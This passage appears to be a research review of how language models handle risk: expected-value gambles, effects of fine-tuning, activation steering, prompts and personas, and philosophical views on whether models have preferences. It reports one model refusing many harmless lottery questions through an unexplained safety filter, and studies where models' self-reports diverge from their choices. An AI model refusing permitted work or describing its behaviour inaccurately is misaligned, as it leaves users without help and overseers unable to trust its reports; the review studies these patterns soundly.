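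Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the thirteen realistic scenarios, and it moved furthest from its baseline in one about its own autonomy. In one version of that scenario, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept an even chance of 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 took the 14. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its mistakes. A chooser who doesn't want more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it, so this answer is poor evidence of an aversion to risk. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were offered a sure 34, compared it with the average of 45, and took the gamble.

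Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. It refused every time when it had to choose plain tokens for itself, and 69 percent of the time when it chose them for a person. It also refused up to a third of the time on some gambles with no story attached. Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 such requests.

Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5.5 as more extremely risk averse, but refusing to answer is different from choosing the sure amount. The refusals seem to depend on how the prompt is worded. In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason, so they are little evidence of how the model weighs risk.

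### Reasoning models and conversational models

Another comparison suggests that a model's training matters as well as its age. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the study that replaced stated odds with past outcomes, tested 20 models, including intermediate training versions, and 360 people in the United States. It used three pairs of gambles, each presented once as gains and once as losses. One pair set an 80 percent chance of 5,000 against a certain 3,500. The gamble averages 4,000, so someone who maximises expected value takes it when the amounts are gains and accepts the certain 3,500 when they are losses, but people often do the reverse.

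The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser. For the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The conversational models weren't close to people either, as the highest correlation between any of the seven models and the human answers was 0.42.

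Training in mathematical reasoning is the likely cause. In the open-weight Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, the version trained for such reasoning was closer to expected value than its conversational counterpart.

Being able to do the arithmetic was not enough to make models choose by expected value. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often partly reversed this. Similarly, Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models calculated the expected value and then chose something else.

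The models also kept closer to expected value when the numbers were easy to use. When a list of past payoffs replaced the odds, the leading reasoning models moved only moderately away from expected value, but most of the open-weight models moved far from it.

The correlations are more trustworthy than the study's estimates of risk attitude. Two versions of prospect theory fitted the human answers about equally well, but one estimated the curvature of the value function at 0.04, which indicates extreme risk aversion, and the other at 0.87, which is close to risk neutral. The second version also estimated a curvature of 0.87 for GPT-5.1, although its choices barely resembled people's. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* used only three basic pairs of gambles, too few to separate the curvature of a chooser's value function from the noise in its choices.

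### Why an earlier comparison found the opposite

*Behavioral Economics of AI* reports that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences. It covers twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Five of its six preference questions are about risk or unknown odds, and the sixth is about waiting for rewards. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four.

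The studies probably disagree mostly because they tested models from different periods. The newest models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* date from 2024, roughly where the Rethink Priorities comparison of older and newer models begins. GPT-4o counts as recent in the first and old in the second. Models may have become more human-like up to 2024 and more neutral afterwards, as developers began to train them for reasoning. Giving the same six questions to the 2026 models would test this.

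The two studies also measure different things. *Behavioral Economics of AI* counts an answer as rational if it fits expected utility with risk aversion, so a model's answers can maximise expected value without counting as rational.

In one question, the model is first given $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50 percent chance of another $1,000. It is then given $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both halves: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. The study treats taking the certain option both times as the rational answer, while people usually take the certain gain but gamble to avoid the certain loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the human pattern in all 100 of their replies. But the options have the same expected value, so a model choosing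 only by expected value could give any combination of answers.

The older models did much better on questions with a correct answer, such as problems about probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational replies to all ten of these questions, while Gemini 1.0 Pro did so for only two. A model in 2024 could therefore be good at probability and still answer preference questions as people do. Many of the 2026 models seem to treat a simple lottery as another problem with a correct answer.

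### Is maximising expected value a risk preference?

In economics, risk neutrality is a risk attitude, with r equal to zero. Someone who always maximises expected value would turn down a certain $4.9 million for a coin flip that pays $10 million or nothing, which would be reckless for almost anyone with ordinary savings. An assistant that chose this way for its user would be taking a position on risk, however it reached the choice.

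Whether it would be a preference is harder to answer, because a chooser could pick the highest average payoff for either of two reasons. It might value every extra dollar equally, or it might simply calculate the average from the numbers in the question without considering what the money is worth to anybody. Either way, it would value a coin flip for $100 at exactly $50, so tests that give only payoffs and probabilities can't distinguish the two.

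Comparing different goods helps a little. The benchmark's scenarios involve years of life, tonnes of grain, test scores and processing speed, and the most neutral models treated nearly all of them like plain numbers. A chooser with views about these goods would probably find that some lose value as the quantity grows. Someone with an r of 0.5, for example, gets more expected utility from a certain $40 than from a coin flip for $100. A chooser with that r who takes the flip because its expected payout is $50 accepts less expected utility, and so is either seeking risk or not consulting its own values.

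Mikaelson and colleagues argue that maximising the expected amount of a good is especially strong evidence of risk neutrality when there is no reason to think that extra units become more valuable. This argument counts against risk aversion only if the choices reflect how much the model values the good, because a model that applies the expected-value formula by habit would make the same choices.

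GPT-5.6 Sol seems to use expected value as a default for questions that look like lotteries, and to abandon it when the sums are large or the subject is one where people are usually advised to be prudent. It gives up nothing for certainty at $10 but 8 percent at $10 million, and it chooses cautiously with teachers' pensions after following expected value almost everywhere else. Neither a fixed r of zero nor a formula applied blindly explains everything the newer models do. A certainty equivalent of 9.5 tokens identifies the default, but it would not have predicted the choice about the pension fund.

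## What does change a model's risk attitude?

GPT-5.6 Sol became cautious when the question was about pensions. Researchers have also deliberately changed models' risk attitudes by training a model further, altering its internal activity or changing the text around the question. All three methods can change the logits and therefore the certainty equivalent, but few researchers report it. Most report how often a model gambled or how much it invested, which can also change when only the choice noise changes.

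### Training on ethical answers

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five tasks, with 100 answers per task. The models named their attitude to risk, rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, chose among the six Eckel–Grossman gambles, and scored from 0 to 10 how much they would put into a stock fund instead of Treasury bonds. In the fifth task, they could invest any part of $10, with a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67 percent chance of losing it. Each dollar invested gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral chooser would invest all $10.

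Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona". Their evidence is stronger for stability across stakes than across tasks. When they multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100, the original rankings explained 45 to 95 percent of the variation in the new ones. But the same model could appear risk-tolerant in one task and risk-averse in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested an average of $9.56 out of $10, which is close to risk neutral, yet its average choice among the six gambles was 2.71, which implies clear risk aversion. Gemma 2 9B invested nothing in the $10 task but gave the stock fund about 7 out of 10.

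Models that ranked safer on an outside leaderboard also tended to be more cautious, but safety rank explained less than 10 percent of the variation in risk rank. To look for a cause, Ouyang and colleagues trained five models on 178 questions with harmless, helpful or honest answers and repeated the risk tasks. Across these models, a rise of ten percentage points in accuracy on ethics questions was associated with a 2 to 8 percent fall in risk appetite, depending on the task.

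Mistral 7B, which had the lowest ethics scores beforehand, changed a great deal.

| Training answers | Self-rating (0–10) | Invested out of $10 | Average gamble (1–6) | Stock fund score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

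Training on all three kinds of answer made Mistral more cautious in every task. Training on only one kind had mixed effects. The version trained on helpful answers became less cautious on two measures and more cautious on the other two. All 100 of its replies described it as risk averse, yet its rating for willingness to take risks was 7.

Less noise cannot explain the whole change. The original Mistral's choices among the six gambles were as spread out as random picks, with an average of 4.50. After the full training, it chose the second gamble every time. Removing noise would normally move the average further above the midpoint of 3.5, but it fell to 2.

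Mistral may have learned a fixed answer instead of a risk attitude. It still chose the second gamble every time, whether the prompt told it to be risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse. Ouyang and colleagues read this as caution that instructions can't override. But a cautious model told to be risk averse might be expected to move to the first gamble, which pays a certain 28, as the version trained on harmless answers did. The published prompt lists the gambles from A to F in order of risk, so a habit of answering "B" would give the same result. Shuffling the labels would test this, but Ouyang and colleagues describe shuffling only for the question about the model's own attitude.

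The regression is also weaker than one would expect from more than 2,000 answers per task, because the ethics scores changed by only five different amounts, one per model. GPT-4o's ethics score fell slightly. Mistral changed in more than ethics, since its score on a sentiment test dropped from 70 to 17 percent.

There is no comparison with a model trained on the same amount of text with no ethical content. That comparison matters because the tone of the training text might change how much risk a model takes, whatever its subject. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) trained copies of GPT-4o mini on invented restaurant reviews and then had them choose between a stock and a bond. The copy trained on favourable reviews chose the stock 51 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the copy trained on unfavourable ones. With good and bad financial news, the figures were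 59 and 34 percent. The differences also appeared in the $10 task and the six gambles. The tone of 178 polite refusals and careful answers might have a similar effect.

Ouyang and colleagues also had Mistral read company earnings calls and predict changes in capital spending on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average prediction fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after the full training, which they attribute to caution. But "no change" and "no information is provided" both scored zero, so a model that had stopped extracting a forecast would also average close to zero. The trained model's scores also had a correlation of only 0.07 with the original's, whereas a model that had only become more cautious should still rank the companies in a similar order.

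### Comparing training stages and ways to shift them

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They also included a mathematics version of Qwen and a Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. Their summary describes the further-trained models as aligned through human feedback, but the mathematics and reasoning models provide little evidence about the effect of such feedback.

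All six models scored as average on a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. Instruction tuning lowered the score by only about 2 points in Llama and 4 in Qwen. It had a larger effect on how far a prompt could move the score, widening the gap between a cautious and an aggressive prompt from 10 points to 27 in Llama and from 20 to 29 in Qwen. The test is crude. One question gives the top score for risk tolerance to a model that chooses a 5 percent chance of $100,000 over options such as $1,000 in cash, although that gamble also has the highest expected value.

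Wang, Li and Chen then fitted a range of utility functions to each model's choices between random pairs of gambles. The best function predicted 94 percent of the tuned Llama's choices and 70 percent of the base version's. For Qwen, the figures were 83 percent and 75 percent, and for the reasoning model, 60 percent. Wang, Li and Chen suggest that the poorly predicted models follow more complicated rules. Choice noise would also make choices harder to predict, and only repeated questions could distinguish the two explanations.

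They also tried to give the models a chosen risk attitude. They generated example choices from a target utility function and measured how often each model agreed with that function on new gambles. Training on the examples helped, but putting up to 40 of them in the prompt did not. The most effective training method was direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the target answer relative to the rejected one. After this training, the models matched 85 to 98 percent of the target's choices. One target had an r of −5, at which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $89.

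Like Buchanan and Foster's trained copies of Llama, these models learned a risk attitude from examples. Wang, Li and Chen also tested whether the attitude carried over to other tasks. It held up fairly well when the models chose among four gambles instead of two. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, the trained models differed most on financial questions and much less on health, ethics, recreation and social life. However, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reports that training a model's general character towards risk aversion also works in settings unlike the training data, and that the amount of training text mattered far more than anything else the study varied.

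### Adding a vector to the activations

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, without changing its weights. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths used Gemma 2 9B's own choices to find which activations to change.

First, Gemma chose between two gambles, each with some chance of $0, $50 and $100. The researchers kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one and repeated this for 3,000 choices. A gamble that Gemma favours survives for longer. Suppose it picks a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

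π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)),

where π measures how strongly it favours each gamble. If the process holds each gamble in proportion to π, moves from z to z′ occur in proportion to π(z)π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)). Swapping z and z′ leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and the proportions persist. The share of time spent on each kind of gamble therefore estimates π.

Next, the researchers gave Gemma the gambles again and asked how much each one appealed to it. They recorded its activations and fitted a regression to predict π from them. The regression weights form the steering vector, v.

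Finally, they gave Gemma new gambles and changed the activations h at one layer to h + cv. A positive c should make it gamble more and a negative c less. This worked on four test gambles, including an 80 percent chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. A vector based on Gemma's stated certainty equivalents worked as well, but one based on the difference between words for risk and words for safety had little effect. The researchers used the same four gambles to choose the most responsive layer, so the effect would probably be smaller on others. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, adding cv made almost no difference, because the model already took the risky option every time.

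The choices also produced a map of Gemma's preferences among gambles, which matched neither expected utility nor prospect theory. Each gamble is a point in a triangle whose corners are a certain $0, $50 and $100. Expected utility adds up utilities weighted by probability, so equally good gambles lie on straight, parallel lines. Prospect theory predicts curves that fan out. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths smoothed Gemma's map and compared it with the others by eye. They used only one standard version of prospect theory, so a different version might fit better. The mismatch with expected utility is harder to fix, because changing r, or even the utility function itself, would leave the lines straight.

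The vectors also changed Gemma's ratings of how risky 150 activities are, such as bungee jumping, and its comments about them. But with the main method, ratings responded most at layer 8 and choices at layer 39, and each layer has its own vector. The effect on ratings is therefore weak evidence that a single internal setting controls both ratings and choices.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of transfer on four open-weight models. The models decided how many cards to turn over in one task and how far to pump up a balloon in another. Vectors derived from a model's own choices changed its behaviour in all 16 combinations of method, model and task. Vectors derived from choices in one task had only about 7 percent as much effect on the other.

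By contrast, vectors derived from descriptions of risk-taking people usually changed the models' answers to personality and risk questionnaires, but did not change behaviour in any of 40 combinations. When Kocielnik and colleagues added one vector of each kind with opposite signs, they could make a model report more risk-taking while taking less risk, or the reverse, in 69 to 89 percent of attempts, depending on the model. A model's description of its own attitude to risk is therefore poor evidence of how it will choose.

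### Instructions, moods and personas

Most users can only change the prompt. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with steering, which changes a model's internal activations directly. They had Gemma 2 9B choose between a stock fund and US Treasuries, and used a second network to split its activations into thousands of features, each linked to a concept. As they strengthened a feature associated with avoidance and caution, the probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly. When they instead told Gemma to be 10 percent more risk averse, then 20 percent and so on, the probability jumped. It also jumped with GPT-5.5, even when the steps were smaller.

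The instruction to be risk averse also caused a mistake unrelated to risk. Gemma had to choose between two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Risk aversion gives no reason to choose the smaller amount, but Gemma chose it once the instruction was strong enough. Steering never caused this mistake. An instruction can therefore make a model look risk averse by making it worse at the task, so a prompt experiment needs some questions where risk is irrelevant.

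*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that prompts designed to induce fear often made models extremely risk-averse. In some settings, Qwen3 8B almost never gambled, so its choices didn't produce a usable curve for estimating a certainty equivalent.

A model given a persona has to infer the described person's attitude to risk. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that models did this reasonably well in simple tasks and worse in complex ones. They gave 400 personas to Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The models first judged each person's attitude to risk, then chose stocks or bonds for them, and finally answered questions used to estimate the parameters of prospect theory. Direct preference optimization improved the parameters that concern losses.

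Another language model had invented the personas, so there were no real choices to compare with the simulated ones. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o's simulated choices with real people's, and the simulated people were too risk averse in all four cities. Models seem to become more or less cautious when a description calls for it, but not reliably by the right amount.

### An irrelevant picture

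In Zheng's main experiment, the change in context gave the models no reason to choose differently. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. The models played six rounds with each stock and saw its result after every round, even when they had chosen the bond.

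Before each choice, the model was shown a picture, such as one of a crying basketball player, and described the memories the picture brought to mind. The instructions stated that the picture had nothing to do with the investment, but models still chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after a positive picture than after a negative one. Their estimates of the probability that the stock was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct values. At the same stated probability, a model was more likely to choose the stock after a positive picture.

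The models were already taking a lot of risk. If q is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10q − 5 dollars, which beats the bond only when q is above 0.8. The odds that the stock is good start even, triple after each gain and fall to a third after each loss, so a risk-neutral player chooses the stock only when gains outnumber losses by at least two. That happens in about 21 percent of rounds, but the models chose the stock in 46 percent.

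The order of the questions partly determines whether the models know the right answer but ignore it, as the paper's title implies they do. The models normally estimated the probability after choosing and seeing the result. When Zheng asked for the estimate straight after the picture, the picture affected both the estimate and the choice. What the models wrote about the picture seems to matter more than the picture itself, which had no significant effect once Zheng accounted for how positive the text was. The GPT-5 models were less easily swayed.

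### How these interventions differ from temperature

A successful intervention changes the gap between the two options' logits, so it can change which option scores higher. Temperature only scales that gap, making the model choose the higher-scoring option more or less reliably. If training or a prompt added 2 to the logit of the sure amount, the earlier model's certainty equivalent would fall from $9 to $7 at every temperature, just as it did when the sure amount was listed first.

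A model's risk attitude may be its own even if it is this easy to change. Holt and Laury's participants also became more cautious when the stakes rose, and few people would say that they therefore had no preferences. But larger stakes are a reason to choose differently and a picture of a basketball player is not, so an attitude that shifts with the picture is harder to attribute to the model than one that shifts with the payoffs.

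Training is a different case, because all of a model's logits come from training. An attitude that researchers add later is as much the model's own as the one it replaces, provided that it guides as wide a range of choices. So far, added attitudes rarely seem to do this. Training on lotteries mostly changed answers about money, and vectors taken from choices about cards had little effect on choices about balloons.

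## Do these regularities amount to a preference?

A test can show that a model reliably takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100. Whether the model prefers the $40 also depends on what a preference is, which philosophers and economists dispute even for people.

### Four views of preference

On the revealed-preference view, which comes from economics, a preference is a pattern of choice. If someone's choices fit a single ranking of the options, that ranking is their preference, whatever goes on in their head. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

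Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Very simple creatures can qualify, because the view doesn't require consciousness. But calling a model cautious explains nothing more if "it always answers B" predicts its choices equally well. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further and defend the claim that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

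The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two co-authors set out the role-play view in 2023. On this view, a model produces a character's words, and any attitude they express belongs to the character. Similarly, an actor who plays a gambler need not like gambling. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to an ordinary chatbot, which by default predicts what a helpful AI assistant would say.

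On mentalist views, a chooser has a preference only if the outcome matters to it. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie (2026) groups ChatGPT with agents that lack epistemic states, values or interests. Someone who agrees could accept every measurement so far and still deny that a model prefers anything.

### What each view requires

The table shows what each view would plausibly require before a risk attitude counts as a risk preference.

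| Test | Revealed preference | Interpretationism | Role-play | Mentalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Yes | Roughly | Within one character | No |
| Coherence (choices fit one ranking) | Yes | Roughly | Within one character | No |
| Resistance to irrelevant context | Yes | Roughly | Unless the context changes the character | No |
| Transfer to action | No | Yes | Within one character | No, but it helps |
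| Something at stake for the chooser | No | No | No | Yes |

The revealed-preference view requires stability and coherence, because without them there is no ranking to infer from the choices. It doesn't require transfer between settings, because someone who prefers safety in lotteries and danger at the poker table simply has two preferences. This standard is easy to meet. A short program that always picks the higher expected value has a risk preference on this view, and so does GPT-5.6 Sol when it chooses between a sure number of tokens and a gamble.

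Interpretationists can tolerate some noise in a model's choices, but they require a preference to explain more than the model's answers to lottery questions. Otherwise, the preference does little more than describe those answers. On the role-play view, a model's attitude to risk can reasonably change when it plays a new character, but not when it sees an irrelevant picture. Mentalists can attribute preferences to a very inconsistent chooser, such as a tired toddler, and deny them to a perfectly coherent one to which nothing matters.

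### The case for coherent utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the best-known claim that models have coherent preferences. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which the model would prefer. They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome's utility is a draw from a normal distribution with its own average μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of preferring x to y is

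Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better, and those models also produced fewer cycles, or failures of transitivity. The three pairwise choices among three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. The largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time.

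Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries. Under expected utility, an even chance of two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs. More capable models' utilities came closer to this, even when a question didn't state the odds. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models.

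On the revealed-preference view, this is good evidence of preferences among outcomes. But a coherent ranking of sure outcomes doesn't determine an attitude to risk. Almost everyone ranks $100 above $40 and $40 above nothing, but people can still differ on whether to take $40 or flip a coin for $100 or nothing. That choice depends on how far apart the three utilities are, and the ranking only gives their order. Only the lottery results bear on risk attitude, and they measure how closely models follow expected utility rather than how cautious they are.

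Models may be least coherent about the size of the differences between utilities. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences. A person who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers broke such rules often enough that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. These judgements were about somebody else, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more hopeful approach, fitting one utility function to fifteen choice tests and accounting for errors separately, because no single test can identify every parameter.

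The low cycle rates also depend on how researchers handle the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent instead of incoherent. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices of 20 models. More capable models again had fewer cycles when choosing which of two questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 when strongly position-biased models were excluded. For choices between occupational tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with 13 models. Some of the apparent gain in coherence among more capable models may therefore come from weaker position bias.

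### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these rankings affect anything besides the next choice. They first repeated the ranking exercise with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers promised each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promise.

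| Entry counted | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome promised | Dispreferred outcome promised | 51.2% |
| Plea for extra effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome promised | No outcome promised | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference, which rules out two easy explanations for it. The models also responded to at least some promised consequences, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

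This is strong evidence that the rankings don't work as incentives, but weaker evidence that they aren't preferences. A conscientious translator might care which charity receives the prize and still translate every text equally well. Similarly, developers train assistants to do every task well. The rankings do seem to affect some behavior. According to Zhou and Ackerman, an earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

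Wang, Lobanova and colleagues linked choice to action more directly by making models do the task they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between completing a set number of items and completing twice as many. The items were either tedious, such as converting temperatures, or creative, such as writing metaphors. At the same output length, most models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, and the difference was larger in more capable models. The researchers argue that developers are unlikely to have trained this in deliberately, since users want tedious work done. Unlike a choice between hypothetical lotteries, this choice has a consequence. But none of the options was a gamble, and because the model does the task in the same reply, the experiment doesn't test whether its choices predict what it does elsewhere.

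### The same gamble inside a task

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, come closest to testing whether lottery answers predict action. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered multiple-choice questions after learning how many points they would gain for a right answer and lose for a wrong one. A refusal scored zero. If a right answer gains s points, a wrong one loses t and the model is right with probability p, answering is worth

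ps − (1 − p)t,

which is positive when p is above t/(s + t). With 1 point to gain and 8 to lose, a model that maximises its expected score answers only when it is more than 89 percent sure. With 8 to gain and 1 to lose, 11 percent is enough, so even a random guess among four options is worthwhile.

In the most extreme version, a right answer gained nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing could never score worse than answering. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6 to 42 percent of the time. When Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a blind pick among four options and kept the same scoring, the models refused 93 to 99 percent of the time.

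Overconfidence may explain part of the difference, because a model that is certain of its answer would expect to lose nothing by giving it, even though GPT-4o's scores imply that it got only about half of these questions right. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that the models could reason about expected value as a separate task, but often failed to do so while also answering a question and judging their own confidence. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, splitting those steps into separate prompts raised GPT-4o's score from −3.21 to −0.05, on a scale where 1 means every answer is right. That is still slightly below the zero it would have scored by refusing every question. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate prompts to do well.

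A lottery test would have predicted these models' refusals very badly. The models are all old, and newer ones may combine the steps without help. Still, the result shows that a model can have the skill of choosing by expected value in a bare gamble without using it elsewhere, so such choices need not reflect a general attitude to risk.

### What models report and what they choose

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares four models' medical decisions with the priorities the models reported. For each case, a model estimated the probability p of a disease and, separately, diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. The expected penalty is then 1 − p for diagnosing and 4p for ruling out. The model should therefore rule the disease out when p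 is below 12.5 percent, diagnose it when p is above 50 percent and defer in between. Deferring has the same penalty whether or not the patient is ill, so it resembles the sure amount in a lottery test.

Yamin and colleagues estimated each model's costs from its decisions. These estimates correctly predicted 61 to 82 percent of the decisions, while the costs that models reported when asked predicted only 24 to 60 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the estimates, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, and such uniform behaviour is easy to fit.

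Another result from Yamin and colleagues is stronger evidence against a fixed preference. When the prompt included the model's own earlier probability estimate, the estimated costs changed substantially, and models became more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly. The model could already work out this probability from the case, so a chooser with settled priorities should have kept the same costs. The estimated costs therefore describe how a model responds to one kind of prompt.

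*Alignment Revisited* (2025) also asks a model for a general principle, then compares it with the model's choice in a concrete scenario. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that both are hypothetical. A model told that it controls a trolley is still only stating what it would do. The same objection applies to the medical cases, since nobody treated a patient on the models' advice. The gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on how researchers elicit them, a problem that *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines.

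### Poker and slot machines

Games require a series of actions instead of one answer. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em at six-seat tables. Each player started with 1,000 chips. The main measure was participation, the share of hands in which a model voluntarily put chips into the pot before the first shared cards appeared. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself, then 30 more at tables with all six models.

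Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered about 18 to 23 percent of hands when playing against copies of themselves, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45 percent. Results varied more between models than between sessions. At mixed tables, four models showed no significant change, while GPT-5.4 played more boldly and Gemini more cautiously. When Rong and colleagues raised the larger compulsory bet from 10 chips to as many as 200, most models entered fewer hands, but Gemini hardly changed.

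The models show stable styles of play in a setting very different from a lottery question, but these styles don't necessarily reflect attitudes to risk. A model may enter many hands because it overrates its cards or expects its opponents to fold. The best strategy for a player who cares only about average winnings also changes as compulsory bets rise, so a model that plays fewer hands is not necessarily being more cautious. The researchers write that models lack preferences "in the human psychological sense".

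The study also included no lottery test, so it can't show transfer between lotteries and poker. Its results can be roughly compared with those from Sun and colleagues' drone, triage and investment tasks, which used earlier models from five of the same developers. An OpenAI model was the boldest of those five in all three tasks, and GPT-5.4 was the boldest at poker. Claude was the most cautious in Sun's tasks but fell in the middle group at poker, where Gemini was the most cautious. The overlap is suggestive at best, since the two studies used different versions of every model.

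In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play simulated slot machines as one of three characters. Each session lasted up to 50 rounds, and in each round the model could bet any amount or stop. A win paid double the bet. One machine paid out half the time, so it broke even on average, another paid out 35 percent of the time, and a third paid out more often after losses. Each character played 50 sessions on each machine, which produced 6,950 decisions in total.

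| Character | Starting balance | Instruction | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Grow steadily while managing risk | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve finances | 37.4 |

The rich character placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions. Dubedy argues that the model reproduced human patterns of risk-taking without being told to, but the instructions largely told it what to do. The characters also differed in both wealth and instructions, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Giving the poor character the rich one's instructions would have separated them.

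The model's descriptions of its own play were unreliable. It often labelled its mood cautious and its strategy risk seeking in the same round, and its risk ratings hardly changed as the poor character kept playing. The poor character bet less when its risk ratings were higher, as a careful player would, though Dubedy sees this as inconsistent too.

The experiment does show that an attitude written into a prompt can govern a long series of actions. This fits the role-play view well, and it is poor evidence that GPT-4.1 has an attitude of its own, since the same model was timid or persistent depending on the character it was given.

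### One mechanism for many characters

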